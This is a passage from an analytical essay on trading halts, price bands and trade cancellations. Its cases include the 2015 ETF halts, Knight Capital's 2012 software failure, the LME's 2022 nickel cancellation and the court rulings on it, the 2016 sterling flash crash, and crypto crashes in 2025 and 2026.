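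The press accounts of that note disagree about the number of halts. The Trade reports 1,278, all of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly exchange-traded funds. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* gives "more than 1,000" in the same 327 products. Most likely, 1,278 was the total for all securities. According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate that these funds had more than 1,000 halts, about 85% of the day's total, and 85% of 1,278 is 1,086. On that reading, trading in the average affected fund halted more than three times. In 2025, the average number of pauses per day was about one thirtieth of the 2015 figure.

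The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some of the funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to net asset value, the value of what a fund holds. A fund's price stays close to that value only while traders can see the prices of the shares inside it and can trade them. Otherwise, even a fund that holds hundreds of companies, which ought to be steadier than any one of them, can trade at a discount.

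That morning market makers often couldn't value the funds. Some of the shares the funds held were in pauses, and the New York Stock Exchange opened its shares by hand, a point made by both The Trade and the SEC staff. Suppose a fund held shares worth $50 at Friday's close, and a few minutes into the session 40% of its holdings, by value, weren't trading. If those shares could have fallen by anywhere from 0 to 20%, the fund's value was uncertain by 8%, or $4. A market maker who didn't want to overpay would bid near the bottom of that range, and lower still because he couldn't sell the missing 40% as a hedge. But the fund's floor might be only 5% below its reference price. The fund would then go into a limit state and a pause because its market makers couldn't value it, even if all its companies were sound.

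(The figures in that example are invented, but the mechanism is close to one that regulators' staff had suspected in 2010.)

Financial Advisor reports the staff's finding that investors' market orders added to the excess of selling and pushed prices down further. An investor who had set a minimum price would not have sold at a steep discount.

Limit Up-Limit Down had solved the problem of uneven halts, and on 24 August every venue stopped trading a paused security at the same moment. But funds and the shares they held, though nearly the same asset, stopped and restarted at different times. Traders who normally keep the two prices together had to work while one of the two wasn't trading. Bands that treat each security separately can't fix this, and tighter bands would have caused more pauses and more gaps.

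Restarting trading was also a weak point. Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a law firm's summary, mentions the staff's concern that exchanges lacked a uniform approach, and Financial Advisor's headline partly blamed NYSE Arca's rules. The exchanges then proposed an amendment on reopening after a pause, and the SEC (2017) put it out for comment.

Under the plan's current text, a pause continues until the listing exchange reports a reopening price. During the pause, the processor publishes the price limits for the auction and the number of times the exchange has extended it. If a technical fault prevents the exchange from reopening, the processor publishes bands three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds, and other venues can start trading within them. The plan's website still describes a looser rule that let all venues resume after one five-minute extension.

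It is hard to say how much the changes helped. Exchange-traded products priced at $3 or more had about two pauses a day in total in 2025, according to the operating committee's averages, far fewer than on 24 August. But that is an average over a whole year, and the changes matter on the rare days when hundreds of companies open late or stop trading together.

### Whether halts calm markets

The usual argument for a halt is that it gives frightened people time to think and buyers time to arrive. Some economists suspect that halts can also speed up selling, because investors who expect trading to stop may rush to sell while they still can, and so bring on the halt they fear. Traders call this the magnet effect.

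Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, studied it with Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the work that Vereckey's article describes. They modelled a market mathematically, with and without a market-wide halt. In the model, a halt leaves investors stuck with their holdings and unable to respond to news until trading resumes. That risk makes shares less attractive as the threshold gets closer. Existing holders want to sell before trading stops, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers who will accept the risk. Prices therefore fall faster near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The possibility of a halt also lowers the general level of prices in the model, even on days without one.

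Chen and his colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Market-wide halts are too rare to provide much data, so they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment and how trading varied with that distance. As the market got closer to a halt, prices swung more, the swings were more often downward, and trading volume rose. Volatility rose faster as the distance approached zero.

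This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a market close to a 7% threshold has just fallen nearly 7%, and markets are usually volatile after a fall that large, whether or not there is a halt. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain this way, but the S&P 500 reached the threshold on only four days in the sample, all during the March 2020 crisis. Settling the question would require comparing those days with the same days without a halt, which is possible only in the model.

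China introduced a market-wide halt with a 5% threshold in January 2016. The market hit the threshold on two of the first four days, and the authorities abolished the halt soon afterwards. Chen argues that 5% is too tight for China because ordinary news moves Chinese shares more than American ones, so the magnet effect starts too easily. He recommends setting thresholds according to how volatile a market normally is, and thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorder before they close a market. In his reading of the data, there were no obvious signs of disorder before the four US halts of March 2020, and the market would probably have been fine without them.

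He may be right, though nobody can rerun March 2020 to check. His distinction between a market that is falling and one that has stopped working is still useful, and the thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% don't account for it. They apply in the same way whether an index drops because thousands of informed people have changed their minds or because the buyers' computers have switched off.

The model also suggests that the 2010 futures pause may have worked because it was short. In the model, halts do harm because traders fear being unable to trade, and hardly anyone fears that for five seconds. A trader who owes money on a position has more reason to fear a fifteen-minute halt. By the same reasoning, the magnet effect should be strongest near the 20% threshold, where a halt would keep investors from trading until the next day. The S&P 500 has never come close enough to that threshold under the current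 rules to test this.

### When the bands themselves are wrong

One processor calculates a share's bands for every venue, so a mistake reaches all of them. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the band data let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, trade at a tiny fraction of their usual price, although nothing had happened to the company. Perrow's complaint that safety devices can themselves cause accidents applies closely here.

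Cancellation is the obvious remedy when this happens, and the current rule still allows it for trades made while no bands existed and for trades that an exchange's own fault let through. TXSE's list does not include a band that arrives on time but is wrong. An exchange official might reasonably treat a nonsensical band as no band at all, but the rule is otherwise meant to avoid that kind of judgment.

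The error was at least easy to see, because anyone could compare the trades with the price a few minutes earlier. A band set a few percent too low would be much harder to spot, and some of the trades inside it would look like ordinary sales on a bad day.

### Trading at night

US exchanges were due to begin trading overnight at 9:00 p.m. New York time on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and others planned to stay open 23 hours a day, five days a week, mainly to serve investors in other time zones. Some private venues already offered night trading, which made up 0.8% of US share trading from April to June 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

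The exchanges' protections vary with the hour.

| New York time | Bands under the plan | Automatic pause | Cancelling trades on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. | None | No | Yes |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | Mostly 5% or 10%, moving with the price | Yes, five minutes | Only in the listed exceptions |
| 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. | None | No | Yes |
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | 20%, fixed for the night | No | Yes |

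The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the overnight bands on 5 August 2026, after receiving no public comments. Each listing exchange sets them from two prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard lot at 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20% below the lower price, and the ceiling is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $40 and climbs to $44 by 7:45 on good results, it can trade between $32 and $52.80 all night. The exchanges chose 20% because private night venues already used it. They end the bands at 4:00 a.m. so that prices can react freely when companies publish news before the opening.

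The bands also have a minimum width. For a share that closes at $1 or more, the floor must be at least $3 below the reference price. A $5 share can therefore fall 60%, to $2, and a share at $3 or less has no floor. The exchanges argue that percentages alone would leave cheap shares with only a few cents of room. That is true of a 40-cent share, but a $5 share would have had a dollar in either direction.

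The real protection for these shares is the exchanges' power to cancel trades, which they have kept at night. NYSE Arca will review overnight trades on the same basis as those in its early and late sessions, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). Nasdaq will do the same for consistency across exchanges, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

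The price bands and the cancellation rule are less consistent overnight than during the day. Outside normal hours, FINRA's threshold for cancelling a trade in a $40 share is 10%. A sale at $35 is inside the overnight band, but if the exchanges use the same scale, it may still be cancelled by morning. The buyer can't be sure of keeping the shares, and at 3:00 a.m. it may be one of very few firms bidding.

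The exchanges decided against automatic pauses at night because a pause has to end in an auction, and they expect too few traders to be awake for the auction to work well. A listing exchange can still declare a halt if it thinks one is needed, and trading in the share then stops until at least 4:00 a.m. Arca will also reject market orders overnight, so a seller there has to set a price.

In May 2026, it was still unclear when trading would resume after a 20% fall in the S&P 500. Such a fall closes the market for the rest of the day, but the day no longer has an obvious end if the next session starts at 9:00 that evening. Arca said it was working with the other exchanges on a rule for resuming trading.

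The exchanges expect the overnight bands to matter very little. In trades on Blue Ocean, a private night venue, they found that about one security came near the 20% limits on an average day, and never one in the S&P 500. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% from the evening price, so its records leave out orders beyond that limit. The exchanges tried to allow for this by counting trades beyond 18%. That correction is sensible for ordinary nights, but an average of them is a poor guide to a night when something goes badly wrong. By the last quarter of 2027, the exchanges hope to use what they learn in the first year to replace the fixed limits with ones that move with the price and are perhaps narrower.

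## Two disputed decisions: Knight Capital in 2012 and London nickel in 2022

A trade can be a mistake because nobody meant to make it or because its price makes no sense. Usually both are true, as when a stop-loss order sells a $40 share for a cent. But in August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital made millions of trades that nobody at the firm wanted, mostly at believable prices, and the exchanges let most of them stand. In March 2022, traders on the London Metal Exchange (LME) bought and sold nickel on purpose at prices the exchange thought meaningless, and the exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades.

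### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to route orders. It took a customer's order and sent smaller ones to trading venues until the customer had all the shares. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to track how many shares had been filled, and stopped sending orders once the total reached 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

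In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the reused setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and now had to buy. Its own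 orders had moved many of the prices against it, and it lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Why the trades stood

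Exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of the 154 stocks because they judged trades by how far the price had moved. In 75 stocks, Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to a price move of over 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half, and the price moved by over 10%. FINRA's threshold is 30% when an event involves 20 or more securities, and a share that Knight's buying pushed from $20 to $22.50 had risen only 12.5%.

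Each of Knight's small orders was for a sensible number of shares at about the market price, and both sides got what they had agreed to. FINRA's definition of a clearly erroneous trade also covers an obvious error in the number of shares, but Knight's error was in the number of orders, which only Knight could see. A pension fund that sold Knight 100 shares at $20.30 could not have known that the customer behind the order already had all the shares it wanted.

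That seems to me the best reason for leaving the trades alone. The sellers may have spent the money or bought something else with it. If "we didn't mean it" were enough to cancel a trade, firms would also be tempted to say it about trades that had merely lost money, as some did under the NASD's 1990 rule.

The drawback was that the error went uncorrected for other traders as well as for Knight. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some of them worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave others better ones. Settlement did not prevent cancellation, because share trades then took three business days to settle. Today's US rule would probably help a firm like Knight even less, because it lets almost every trade inside the price bands stand.

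### Why nobody stopped Knight sooner

The SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 that requires brokers to have automatic limits on orders before they reach the market. Most of it took effect in July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. Knight had limits, but had not connected them to the router.

The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it held and those it owed. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, Knight would have passed $2 million within a second. A cut-off at that level would have stopped the router almost immediately, but it might also have tripped on ordinary days.

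Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring program sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

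Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, is normally a sensible response to a bad release. Here the earlier state contained the fault, so Power Peg began running on those servers too.

Knight also had a price check that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quote. The check did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. Even if it had, it would have done little against a large number of orders near the market price.

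Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule. The SEC also criticised Knight for fixing earlier failures too narrowly. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could send bad orders.

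WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's briefing, concluded that brokers need kill switches, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. European rules drawn up in 2016 also require venues that allow automated trading to have a kill switch that can cancel a member's unexecuted orders, and a policy on members' own kill switches. The High Court's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) includes the text of these rules because the nickel case partly depended on them. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have been left with whatever it bought before someone used one.

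### The nickel squeeze

The nickel price rose over three trading days in March 2022, mostly through deliberate trades. It moved very fast near the end, but the rise as a whole was not a flash event.

The LME is the world's main market for industrial metals. Its most heavily traded nickel contract is an agreement to deliver the metal in three months. Several companies had sold nickel through these contracts without buying it first, which traders call being short, and lost money as the price rose. The best known was Tsingshan, a large Chinese user of nickel.

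An exchange's clearing house makes its members post cash, called margin, to cover possible losses. Suppose a company is short 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $29,000 a tonne. At $48,000 it is down $19 million, and at $80,000 it is down $51 million. If it can't find the cash, it has to buy nickel to close its position. Its buying raises the price, and with it the margin every other short seller owes. This is a short squeeze, and traders who know which companies have to buy can hold out for a higher price.

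The exchange could see only part of this. A review it commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that three of the ten largest short positions were held entirely through private deals off the exchange, and another five were held partly that way. Each of the ten was spread across five brokers on average.

The table draws on the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), the High Court's ruling, and the *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

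| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 March, close | $28,919 | Record margin call during the day |
| Monday 7 March, close | $48,078 | Three members had paid margin late |
| Tuesday 8 March, 1:00 a.m. | $49,208 | Market opened |
| 4:49 a.m. | About $60,000 | Staff switched off the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Peak |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | Exchange suspended nickel trading |
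| 12:05 p.m. | | Exchange cancelled all trades since midnight |

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, had considered Monday's rise orderly because Russia had invaded Ukraine and traders feared for nickel supplies. He woke at about 5:30 on Tuesday, saw the price still climbing and found no news to explain it. By 5:50 he had decided that the price no longer sensibly reflected the value of physical nickel.

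### Why the exchange cancelled

At 9:00 that morning Chamberlain and at least 24 colleagues discussed what to do about the night's trades.

If the trades had stood and the clearing house had based margin on their prices, members would have owed another $19.75 billion. The exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four others were at risk. When a member with a short position defaults, the clearing house takes over the position and has to buy nickel to close it, which pushes up the price and may cause the next default. Adrian Farnham, who ran the clearing house, called this a "death spiral".

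They also considered letting the trades stand but basing margin on Monday's closing price. The extra margin would then have been only $570 million, according to the Court of Appeal, or $750 million, according to the High Court. Farnham refused because the clearing house would have been guaranteeing trades at up to $100,000 a tonne with deposits based on $48,000. If a buyer at $100,000 had defaulted, the clearing house could have lost $52,000 a tonne. Those at the meeting also rejected repricing the trades, since that would have imposed deals nobody had agreed to.

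The remaining option was to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the last point he trusted, Monday's close, and cancelled everything after midnight. This was crude, because it also cancelled a trade at $49,208 just after the opening, only about 2% above Monday's close.

A percentage threshold would have cancelled fewer trades. If the line had been 30% above Monday's close, at about $62,500, trades made before 4:49 would probably have stood. But the clearing house would then have had to base margin on a price near $62,500. Scaling down roughly from the $19.75 billion estimate, I get a margin call of about $9 billion, compared with Monday's record total of $7.05 billion. This suggests that a narrower cancellation would still have left members at risk of default.

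The exchange also had to decide quickly because margin was due within hours, even though the nickel sold that night was not due for delivery for three months. If members had paid nearly $20 billion at Tuesday's prices, the exchange could have cancelled the trades only by returning that money, possibly after some of the firms had already failed. The suspension notice had provisionally kept margin based on Monday's closing price, which gave the exchange the morning to decide.

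### The case against the exchange

Elliott, a hedge fund, had expected nickel to rise and bought options to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. It sold nickel during the spike and said the cancellation cost it $456 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million. Both accepted that the LME could suspend trading but argued that it had no right to cancel trades.

They mainly argued that the market had been working. Their expert, Andrew Dodsworth, a former head of market operations at the LME, said that a market is orderly if traders can reach it, orders match, prices reach everyone promptly and there is no sign of errors or abuse. On that test, a violent squeeze is still orderly. Companies that had sold nickel they did not have needed to buy it, and the price reflected how urgent that need was.

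They also complained that Chamberlain had taken calls from members worried about margin but had not consulted the traders who would lose from a cancellation. They thought the LME should have used Monday's price for margin and, at most, cancelled the trades made after the market became disorderly. They accused it of protecting some traders from their own bad decisions at the expense of others.

The High Court dismissed the claims in November 2023. No law or exchange rule defines an orderly market, and the judges held that the LME could reasonably use its own approach. That approach was consistent with guidance from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which looks for an accurate relationship between a contract's price and the commodity's. The judges found no sign that anyone had used Dodsworth's criteria before his report. They admitted that the LME's position sounded like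 the "elephant test", meaning that you know one when you see it, but they thought an exchange was more like a zoologist than a judge and could be trusted to recognise an orderly market.

Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. The Court of Appeal held that the LME must follow a published policy when it cancels a trade as an error without both sides' consent, but doesn't need one to cancel trades in exceptional circumstances when the whole market is disorderly. The court thought it might even be undesirable to define "exceptional" in advance. Elliott won some smaller points, including that its unfinished trades could count as property under human rights law. But the court held that those trades had always carried the risk of lawful cancellation, so the LME had taken nothing from Elliott. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* quotes the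 judge calling the price rise "a once in a generation event".

On 29 January 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the LME. Financial News' *Elliott denied LME nickel crisis appeal at Supreme Court* reported that the court refused because Elliott had raised no arguable point of law. Three other lawsuits had been waiting on the result, and Fastmarkets, in *LME nickel verdict shows the rules matter*, had expected them not to proceed if the appeal failed.

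The judges asked whether cancelling the trades was lawful and rational, not whether it was the best choice, and they gave the exchange latitude as an expert body acting under pressure. UK law also protects exchanges from damages for regulatory decisions unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights.

### The price bands and the fine

The LME had price bands, but they worked differently from the American ones. The system rejected orders outside the band, and a trader could then contact the exchange's operations staff, confirm that the price was intentional and have the trade accepted. The staff treated the bands as a check for typing errors and runaway programs.

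On Monday staff in Hong Kong widened the nickel band from $2,350 to $6,000 to keep up with the price. At about 4:49 a.m. on Tuesday, as traders asked them to allow higher prices, they switched the bands off. The price rose from $60,000 to its peak in the next 79 minutes. Nobody had trained the staff to tell senior managers before switching off the bands. They sent their usual emails about the rising price, but to mailboxes that nobody read overnight. Chamberlain cancelled the trades without knowing that the bands were off, and senior managers found out on about 9 March.

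In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange of this kind.

The High Court judges thought switching off the bands made no real difference, because traders could have phoned to get genuine trades accepted anyway. The FCA, however, found that the price rose faster than it could have if the bands had worked as designed. I think the two views can be reconciled, because the judges were considering the bands as staff actually ran them, with exceptions for anyone who asked, and the FCA's complaint was that staff ran them that way. Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange* reports that the LME now accepts that the price rose more quickly than it would have if certain systems had worked properly. But Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly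 market control weaknesses* (2025) points out that the FCA did not have to decide whether working bands would have been enough.

After the crisis the LME introduced a daily limit of 15% above or below the previous close. Had that limit applied from 4 March, nickel could not have traded above about $38,200 on 8 March or passed $100,000 until 17 March. The limit would not have ended the squeeze, and short sellers might have been unable to buy because nobody would sell at the limit price. But they would have had days to find money. They got that time anyway because the market stayed shut until 16 March, while Tsingshan arranged support from its banks. The LME also now requires weekly reports of positions held off the exchange, which would have made the danger easier to see.

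### A fixed rule or a judgement

The American test would have worked badly for nickel. The price took several hours to reach $100,000, so most trades were probably close to the last sale, FINRA's usual reference price. Applied strictly, the test would have let nearly all of them stand, and the clearing house would have faced its $19.75 billion margin call. Chamberlain's discretion mattered mostly because it let him choose an older reference price.

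Discretion would not have led to a better decision in Knight's case. An official with Chamberlain's freedom could have saved Knight most of its $460 million, but only by taking it from thousands of traders who had done nothing wrong. The next broker with a faulty program would have expected the same help. The failure threatened Knight, which soon merged with another firm, but the SEC's findings show no sign that it endangered the clearing house.

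The strongest argument against giving an exchange discretion to cancel trades is that it discourages the people whose selling could end a squeeze. Oliver Wyman found that too few people were willing to bet against the rise in nickel. The Court of Appeal said that if Elliott had thought about the LME's rules that night, it should have seen a real risk of cancellation. A seller who does think about that risk will want a higher price or will stay out, and the reason to stay out grows stronger as the market becomes more extreme. I don't know how large this effect is, but it may be small if traders believe that an exchange will cancel trades like this only once in a generation.

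Discretion also leaves the exchange open to suspicion of self-interest. The LME and its clearing house are profit-making companies with the same owner, and the clearing house stood to lose if members defaulted. The courts were satisfied that both companies had acted for the market as a whole, but the question would not have arisen if they had been following a rule fixed beforehand.

I would keep a fixed price test for individual errors and reserve the power to cancel more widely for cases where the clearing house is in danger. The LME could also have published how it would choose the cut-off while keeping its discretion over whether to cancel. If traders had known that a cancellation would go back to the previous day's close, they would at least have known that every trade after midnight was at risk.

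## Markets with no common halt: sterling in 2016 and bitcoin in 2025 and 2026

The London Metal Exchange could suspend nickel trading because the trades that worried it were on its own system and went through its own clearing house. No one has that control over the currency market, where banks, brokers and trading platforms deal with each other around the clock and across borders. Cryptocurrencies also trade day and night, on exchanges in many countries and through blockchain programs that run without an operator.

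### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on Friday 7 October 2016, the pound was worth about $1.26. It then fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in around 40 seconds and regained most of the loss within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). The paper, by Bank of England staff, uses data from a Thomson Reuters platform that handled between 5% and 10% of immediate ("spot") trading in pounds and dollars.

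The market coped with the selling in the opening seconds. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* reproduces parts of the official investigation by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11, the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 while about £252 million changed hands on the Reuters platform, nearly all of it from sellers accepting existing bids. The gap between the best bid and the best offer hardly changed until about 00:07:14. Three seconds later there were almost no bids left, and the price jumped from one trade to the next. Bids returned after about half a minute, thinned out again shortly after 00:09 and began to build up at about 00:09:30.

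Noss and colleagues estimated how far the selling alone should have moved the price. Their model relates past price changes to imbalances between buy and sell orders, and allows for traders who split one large order into many small ones. It estimated a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound's initial 1.8% fall, up to 00:07:15, is within that range, but the full fall was more than three times the upper estimate.

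The most likely explanation for the rest is that buyers left. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* blames investment banks and other dealers for leaving the market. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives significant weight to the time of day, when it was night in London and staff in Asia were handling sterling with less experience and lower risk limits. It also points to banks that had sold options and had to sell pounds as the pound fell, to hedge what they might owe. Stop-loss orders may have added to the selling.

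### What the futures pause did

CME's automatic safeguards stopped trading in sterling futures during the fall. A similar pause in 2010 seems to have helped, or at least did no obvious harm. The 2016 pause may have made things worse, because many dealers in the much larger spot market use the futures price as a guide in setting their own bids and offers. Without that price, a cautious dealer's program may widen its quotes or withdraw them. According to the BIS, the futures stop and the shortage of orders on the main spot platform together encouraged "further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues".

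Nobody has measured this effect for that night. Noss and colleagues find it hard to know how much weight to give it, and the timing doesn't settle the question because the selling that halted futures trading was also using up the bids in the spot market.

A later accident gives some support for this. A cooling failure at a Chicago data centre shut CME's markets for about 11 hours, and the gap between bids and offers for euros and dollars grew to three to eight times its usual size, according to a Swiss National Bank report described on Stockopedia. But the same failure also took down EBS, the main platform for spot trading in euros and dollars, so the gap may have widened because traders lost a price guide, a place to trade, or both. An 11-hour outage is also weak evidence of what a short pause would do.

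### Why nobody could halt the pound

Stopping the Reuters platform would have left at least 90% of spot sterling trading running elsewhere. Watkins argued in *The GBP Flash Crash* that the halts futures exchanges use don't look viable for currencies, which trade on hundreds of venues. He has an interest in the question because he runs a currency broker that would have to obey any such halt, but it is hard to see who would order one.

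Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, a set of slides on the New York Fed's website, adds that the decline began on several venues within microseconds of each other. He counts about 15 seconds of falling prices followed by 30 seconds of dysfunction. Programs can make thousands of trades in 15 seconds, and Sinclair thinks firms that were receiving every price update had time to get out. Officials could not call each other that quickly, so a halt would have to be automatic. US price bands can be automatic only because two processors collect prices from every venue, and the currency market has no equivalent of those processors.

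### Five versions of the low

By morning there was no agreement on how far the pound had fallen. Thomson Reuters cancelled an outlying trade that had put the low at $1.1378, IBTimes UK's *Pound hit by 'flash crash' in Asia before limping back up* reported. It then confirmed $1.1491 as the lowest trade on its platform, according to Finance Magnates' *Thomson Reuters Officially Confirms GBP/USD Lowest Spot Rate*, while brokers' lows ranged from below $1.10 to above $1.20. Thomson Reuters also published a "market low", which Markets Media explains as a price at which at least £5 million traded within three minutes. A group of banks also sought to set its own low, Risk.net reported in *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*.

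| Version of the low | Dollars per pound | Fall from $1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters trade, later cancelled | 1.1378 | 9.7% |
| Lowest Reuters trade that stood | 1.1491 | 8.8% |
| Reuters "market low" | 1.1500 | 8.7% |
| Group of banks | 1.18 | 6.3% |
| Individual brokers | Below 1.10 to above 1.20 | Under 5% to over 12% |

The low matters because it determines which customers' orders the banks should have carried out. Suppose a company had told its bank to sell £1 million if the pound fell to $1.17. If the low was $1.18, the order never took effect, and the company still has its pounds, worth about $1.24 million after the recovery. If the low was $1.1491, the bank was right to sell, perhaps at $1.15, and the company is $90,000 worse off. A customer who had asked to buy at $1.16 would want the low to be $1.1491. The banks choosing the low were parties to these orders, so they had some interest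 in which figure was used.

Spot trades in pounds and dollars normally settle two business days later, so there was time to void them. But each platform could void only its own trades, and the market as a whole had no agreed test for which trades to void.

The official response was a code of conduct. In BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), the committee's chairman, Guy Debelle, said that the drafters of a new global code for currency trading had taken up the question of how firms might best determine the low. That would make the next dispute over the low more orderly, but it would not stop the fall. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that no systemic financial institution had suffered material losses, which perhaps explains why nobody pressed for more, though his remark did not cover the banks' customers.

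### Crypto, 10 October 2025

At 4:50 p.m. on Friday 10 October 2025, after US share markets had closed for the weekend, Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff increase on China. Crypto markets were still open and fell sharply. In *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, White calls the fall the most dramatic flash crash in crypto's history. She is a longstanding critic of the industry and expects worse.

Much of the selling was automatic. Crypto exchanges lend customers money to make larger bets, and a program sells a customer's holding when the deposit runs low, which traders call a forced liquidation. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin. If bitcoin falls 9%, only $100 of her money is left, and the program sells everything to protect the lender. That sale lowers the price, which triggers the liquidation of another trader who had borrowed a little less.

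The nickel squeeze was also self-reinforcing, but the LME's managers had a morning to decide which price to use. At the crypto exchanges, liquidation programs acted on prices automatically, before anyone there could have questioned them.

Prices also moved far apart between exchanges. An exchange that values its customers' holdings at its own prices will liquidate them when buyers disappear there, even if the coin's price is holding up elsewhere. Two traders with identical positions on different exchanges could therefore end the evening with very different results.

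Any one exchange could have halted its own market, but no authority could halt them all. If one exchange had halted alone, sellers would have moved to others, as happened to the New York Stock Exchange in 2010. The halt would also have trapped customers who wanted to sell before their debts exceeded the value of their holdings.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, left the trades in place and compensated some of the customers it had liquidated. Compensation avoids a problem with cancellation, which can hurt a buyer who has already resold. Suppose an exchange sells a customer's coin for $60 when it is worth $100 elsewhere. If the exchange pays the customer $40, every trade stands and the buyer keeps the profit. Compensation also works after settlement, because nobody has to return anything.

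Compensation depends on the exchange being able and willing to pay, and the exchange decides for itself who qualifies. A small exchange might not survive compensating users after a large crash.

Price alone would have been a poor way to identify erroneous trades that evening, because the tariff threat was real news and bitcoin did not settle back to its old price as sterling had. By late November, Fortune (2025) reported that bitcoin had lost about half a trillion dollars in value and that investors had pulled billions from bitcoin funds that month.

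### Kraken, 21 November 2026

The next case was much smaller, and the price was almost certainly wrong. Kraken, a US crypto exchange, runs separate order books for bitcoin in US dollars and in Canadian dollars. Heavy selling hit its Canadian-dollar books from about 20:00 UTC on Friday 20 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Kraken* (2026). Bitcoin traded there at about C$33,750 between 07:00 and 07:15 the next morning and touched C$24,250 between 08:00 and 08:15. It was back in line with other markets by 13:00.

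The low of C$24,250 was about US$16,900 at the Bank of Canada's latest exchange rate. Cole (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*, reports that this was nearly 71% below the price elsewhere, which implies that bitcoin was trading elsewhere at about US$58,000, or C$84,000. Someone who sold a tenth of a bitcoin at the low got C$2,425 for something worth about C$8,400. Prices on Kraken's US-dollar book stayed close to the wider market throughout.

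Cole cites an analysis of Kraken's trade records that found 122 trades, covering 10.69 bitcoin, at prices below the equivalent of US$20,000 per bitcoin. By those figures, the sellers received about $410,000 to $440,000 less than their bitcoin was worth. There were other losses because Canadian-dollar prices for ether and several other coins were also out of line.

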